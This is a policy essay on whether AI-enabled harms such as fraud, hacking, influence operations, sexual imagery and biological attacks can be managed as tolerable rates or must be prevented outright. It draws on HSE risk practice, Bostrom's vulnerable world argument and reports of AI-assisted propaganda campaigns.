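Risk thresholds are more principled, but it is hard to tell whether a model meets one. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of thousands of valves, but there are no comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

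If HSE's limit for multiple deaths tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, an attack that killed a million people would have to be less likely than 1 in 100 million a year. No test of an AI model could confirm a probability that low.

AI companies rarely state how much risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance because its policy did not define "severe harm" or quantify "acceptable" risk. The paper recommended stating a maximum probability for harm of a given severity, such as a number of deaths.

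*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies instead rely on capability thresholds and on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Marginal risk can be small for every model even when the total is large. If each of 20 new models raises the yearly chance of a terrible attack by 0.1 percentage points, each developer can call its contribution minor, but the 20 models together add two percentage points.

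### Five tests

A managed steady state is a rate, such as 1,000 cases a year. It makes sense to manage a harm as a rate if the harm passes five tests:

- Each incident does limited harm, and someone can repair the damage or compensate the victim.
- Incidents happen often enough for defenders to learn from them.
- Incidents are largely independent, so that one doesn't bring thousands of others with it.
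- Someone can count them, at least roughly.
- Defence improves with experience.

Whether attacks are independent is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect the average number of victims. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of being hacked in a given year. If the attacks are independent, about 100 firms will be hacked each year, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120, so an insurer can plan for the claims. But if all the firms use the same program and a single flaw exposes them all, there may be no victims for 99 years and then 10,000 in one year. The average is still 100 a year, but an insurer that had set aside money for 120 claims would go bankrupt, and the firms would be competing for the same few repair specialists.

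### Thirty years at 2%

Rare catastrophes fail most of these tests, even when enforcement makes them much less likely. If the chance of an attack each year is p, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one attack in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 45% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.03% | 1% |

Halving the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1% would be a great achievement, but it would still leave about a one-in-four chance of an attack within 30 years. To lower that 30-year chance to 1%, a government would have to cut the yearly chance about 60-fold from 2%.

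Partial success against fraud helps immediately. If criminals commit a million frauds of $1,000 each a year, a 30% cut saves $300 million annually. The government can also see that its policy worked. If the frauds are independent, chance alone would change the yearly total by only a few thousand cases, so a fall of 300,000 would be far too large to be luck.

A government that halved the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack might never know it had done so. The chance of going 30 years without an attack is 55% if the yearly risk is 2%, and 74% if it is 1%. Thirty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that the policy had worked, or even that the danger had been as high as officials thought.

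Halving the risk can still justify a large budget, because it saves many lives on average. But most years would have no deaths, and then one year would have perhaps 100,000, when it would be too late for a government to prevent them by spending more.

### Bostrom's case for near-total prevention

Some people conclude that governments should try to stop every such attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument in 2019, and it applies to technology in general, including AI. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical response, quotes his definition of devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over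 a decade.

Bostrom thinks the world is vulnerable because police can't reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and countries can't reliably cooperate even on the most serious problems. People's motives also vary so much that someone would probably use a technology capable of destroying civilization, which he calls a "black ball".

The argument depends on how many people would cause a global catastrophe if they could. Suppose one person in 10 million would, or about 800 worldwide. If police stopped 99% of them, eight would still succeed. Even if police stopped 99.9%, there would be about an even chance that someone got through. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause such a catastrophe. If there were only eight, and police had a 99% chance of stopping each, there would be about an 8% chance that anyone succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin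 attack is evidence that the number isn't zero, but nobody knows what it is.

Extracts from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describe these considerations as a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general defence against black balls would require.

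Surveillance thorough enough to stop nearly everyone would be a grave harm. It would intrude on billions of innocent people every day, even if no attack were coming. A government could also use it to find its opponents and make itself impossible to remove. Suppose surveillance cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 0.1%, but created a 1% yearly chance of permanent tyranny. Over 30 years, the chance of an attack would fall from 45% to 3%, but the chance of tyranny would be 26%.

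These numbers are invented, and someone who thought tyranny much less likely could reach the opposite conclusion. But abuse of total surveillance would fail the same tests as a biological attack. Its victims might be unable to undo it, and the government responsible could stop anyone from counting them.

A biological attack could be terrible without meeting Bostrom's definition, which would require more than a billion deaths. Governments can also watch materials more closely than they can watch people. Checking orders for synthetic DNA affects a small number of laboratories, whereas monitoring everyone who might misuse a model affects nearly everyone.

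### How each harm does on the tests

The table applies the five tests to seven kinds of AI misuse. The entries are judgements, and each kind includes exceptions.

| Harm | Limited and repairable? | Frequent? | Independent? | Countable? | Does defence improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Hacking of ordinary firms | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
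| Influence operations | Usually | Yes | Partly | Poorly | Unclear |
| Sexual images of adults | No | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Partly |
| Images of child abuse | No | Yes | Mostly | Poorly | Partly |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Only small ones | Only small ones | No | Mostly | Slowly |
| Biological weapons | No | No | No | Attacks, but not plots | Unproven |

Card fraud is the easiest of these harms to tolerate because banks refund nearly all of it, so a theft that could have emptied one person's account becomes a small cost shared by every customer. Investment scams are much harder to tolerate because a victim can lose a lifetime's savings, and many get nothing back. A refund rule can make a type of fraud more tolerable even if it doesn't prevent a single case, but it doesn't help the trafficked workers whom some gangs force to run the scams.

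Ordinary firms can recover from most hacking if they have backups and insurance. The main weakness is that thousands of firms use the same software and cloud providers, so one attack can harm many of them at once. An attack on a large manufacturer can also stop work at its suppliers. Governments can help keep hacking manageable by making firms less dependent on a single supplier, even if the average number of attacks stays the same.

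Critical infrastructure, such as power and water, needs a different target for each size of attack. If hackers shut down a town's water plant for two hours, the operator can repair the damage, tell other plants how the hackers got in and treat the incident as one of many. A two-week power cut across a region in winter could kill people in hospitals and unheated homes. A regulator could borrow HSE's method by setting a maximum probability for an attack that kills 50 people, then making operators reduce the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable. But HSE's figures come from accidents, and past failure rates are a poorer guide to attacks because a hacker who learns that a plant has strengthened one defence can look for another way in.

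Biological weapons meet almost none of the conditions for holding harm at a tolerable level. Defenders would learn something from small incidents, but a society can't plan to learn from a series of pandemics. If one group published a method that worked, others could copy it, so attacks wouldn't be independent either. Vaccines and protective equipment may improve, but nobody can test them against an engineered pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Policy therefore has to keep aiming for zero attacks.

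### When the victim can't be made whole

AI-generated sexual images of adults meet the test of frequency, and each new victim is usually a separate case. They fail the test of repair because a court can award a victim money and a platform can delete the images it knows about, but neither can guarantee that nobody kept a copy. Police also could not tell whether the harm had reached a target level, because the images are too hard to count.

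A government may still have a roughly stable number of cases because it has run out of affordable ways to reduce them. But a risk in HSE's middle band is tolerable only while someone keeps looking for reasonable ways to reduce it. For example, if a new tool made it cheap to remove copies from every major platform, a level of harm that was tolerable the year before would no longer be tolerable.

A target level would be even harder to defend for images of child abuse. HSE admits that regulators have no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's. The response to the Lyme Bay deaths suggests that the public expects much more protection for children than an average risk would justify.

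Officials should also count known abuse images separately from new ones. Hash matching stops only copies of known images, so a combined total could fall while people were making more new ones.

### What AI has done for propaganda

Influence operations are covert campaigns to shape what people believe, often on behalf of a government. AI has made them cheaper and larger, but there is little evidence so far that they have changed many minds.

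Election disinformation operations used to take a lot of people. Russia's operation around the 2016 US election employed a team of 400, who published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that the operation reached 126 million Facebook users, but notes that researchers still debate what effect it had.

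*Generative propaganda* studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it began using AI. After it did, the site published more disinformation on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is some of the best evidence that AI helps propagandists in practice, but the extra articles add to the site's influence only if people read them. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

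OpenAI rates the campaigns it catches on an impact scale from 1 to 6, and few have scored above 2. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported the first campaigns it had rated high-impact, giving a Russian one a 5 and an Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Russians ran a supposed Latin American think tank under an invented leader, Mia Clark, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

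The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though few readers reacted to the articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake social media accounts. The operators benefited from the outlets' reputations, which are harder to mass-produce with AI than comments are.

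A high score on OpenAI's scale means a campaign reached a wider public or provoked fact-checks and official denials. It doesn't measure how many people believed the story. The Bolivian government's denial suggests the rumour spread widely, but the denial might have stopped people from believing it.

AI search tools may make propaganda more credible by repeating its claims. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video was linked to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

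*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. This probably understates how many people such errors could reach, because about 40% of voters in another survey had received election details from an AI search summary, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

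Xinhua also reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-made political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project called its count "almost certainly" too low. But the total measures the spread of the technology better than the harm, because many of these advertisements came from American campaigns or their supporters, and using AI in an advertisement isn't misuse unless it deceives or harms someone.

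On this evidence, most influence operations can be managed by keeping their rate tolerable, because they are frequent and have small effects. But they are hard to count. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that investigators used to spot fake accounts by their repetitive posts, a clue that AI can remove. Reports from OpenAI and other companies cover only the campaigns each company catches. Defence also does not always improve with practice. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation between the US government, the states and industry was weakening before the 2026 midterm elections.

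The effects may not stay small. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that groups of cooperating AI agents could imitate real communities and manipulate beliefs across a whole population, though they say the outcome isn't predetermined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which considers the danger in Africa, leaves testing such effects to future research. The Soufan Center (2026) describes another possible harm, that people stop believing any source. A government can correct a false story about a water supply, but restoring general trust would be much harder, especially if nobody trusts its corrections.

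Small effects also matter more in elections. If a campaign moves one voter in 1,000 from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.2 percentage points. That is enough to change the result only in a very close race, but a refund can't repair the harm. Officials could therefore accept that some propaganda will always circulate, but treat any campaign that targets a close race as a serious incident and investigate it.

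### People who bear the harm but don't set the level

The people who decide how much misuse is tolerable are often not the ones harmed by it. Women and girls are the main targets of nudify services, children can't vote, and older people can lose savings they have no time to earn again.

An average can hide how heavily a harm falls on one group. Suppose a country of 10 million people has 1,000 victims of AI-made sexual images a year, or 1 in 10,000 people. If all the victims are among the country's 200,000 teenage girls, each girl's risk is 1 in 200.

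Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recognises that a low average risk can hide a higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, at greater risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity despite the low average risk.

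One reply to the objection is to set a limit for the most exposed group as well as a target for the country. HSE's upper limits are similar, because they protect each individual regardless of the benefits to everyone else. Koessler and colleagues also favour stricter limits for AI where vulnerable groups are at risk. In the example above, the government would have to act on the 1 in 200 risk and couldn't offset it by reducing card fraud.

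Others reply that elected politicians are entitled to make such decisions. IChemE's *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, from a professional body for chemical engineers, accepts that one group may get the benefits of a risk while another bears the harm. It says that in Britain, Parliament sets the framework for major industrial hazards after consulting people from both groups. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set AI risk thresholds. This is a good reason not to let an AI developer set the level, since it profits from a looser limit. But political legitimacy is less reassuring to people who had no vote and were not consulted, such as a 14-year-old.

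Compensation helps if the people who benefit pay for it. British banks refund most victims of bank-transfer scams and can pass the cost on to all their customers. But applying this approach to sexual images would amount to charging companies a fee for each victim, and many victims would rather the image had never existed than receive the money.

Every enforcement budget implies some level of harm, so refusing to name the level protects nobody. Publishing an estimate at least lets victims challenge it. The estimate doesn't show, however, that the people a policy will fail to protect have agreed to bear that harm. Managing a harm may still be justified without their agreement, but a stable national total doesn't prove that the harm is tolerable, particularly when victims can't recover what they lost.

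### What a stable total can hide

Even for fraud, harm to the worst-affected victims can grow while the number of cases or the total loss stays steady. The table covers three years in an invented town.

| Year | People who lose $1,000 | People who lose $100,000 | Victims | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | $1.99 million |
| 2 | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | $3.97 million |
| 3 | 470 | 35 | 505 | $3.97 million |

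In the second year, the number of victims stays the same while losses double. In the third, losses stay the same and the number of victims halves, but more people than ever lose $100,000. An official could report a stable figure each year by choosing which total to publish. The opposite of the third year happened with British card fraud between 2016 and 2025, when total losses hardly changed but many more people lost money and each lost less.

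The simplest remedy is to publish how many cases exceed each of several sizes. Safety regulators do this for accidents with an FN-curve, which plots how often an event kills N or more people against N. For fraud, a similar chart could count losses above $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, or losses above 10% and 50% of the victim's savings. Measuring losses against savings would account for the fact that losing $10,000 harms some people much more than others.

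Other harms need their own measures of severity:

- For sexual images, officials could count how many victims faced threats, how many had their images shared, and how long platforms took to remove them.
- For hacking, they could record how many days each victim was out of action and how many were hit through the same supplier. The second figure would warn that attacks were becoming less independent.
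- For influence operations, the number that reach a wide public matters more than the number that companies shut down. By a simple count, the two campaigns OpenAI exposed in October would add as much as two that nobody noticed.
- For biological weapons and major infrastructure attacks, officials can count near misses, such as suspicious DNA orders that a supplier almost filled or intruders found inside a power company's control systems.

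Counts of each harm should be published separately and broken down by age and sex, so that a fall in fraud against young adults can't hide a rise among pensioners. A single severity index would be easier to follow, but someone would have to decide how many shared images equal one case of extortion, and changing those weights could turn a rise in the index into a fall.

Officials also need sources that don't depend on victims' reports, such as the ONS's crime survey and the same searches for nudify tools repeated regularly. Counts of near misses can mislead too, since they may rise only because inspectors are looking harder. Officials should therefore also record how many checks inspectors made.

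Small numbers of severe cases also vary by chance. In the invented town, the rise from 10 large losses to 30 is very unlikely to be chance if the cases are independent, but the rise from 30 to 35 could easily be. A government could decide in advance what increase in severe cases would trigger a review, so that officials can't later dismiss an increase by pointing to a stable total.
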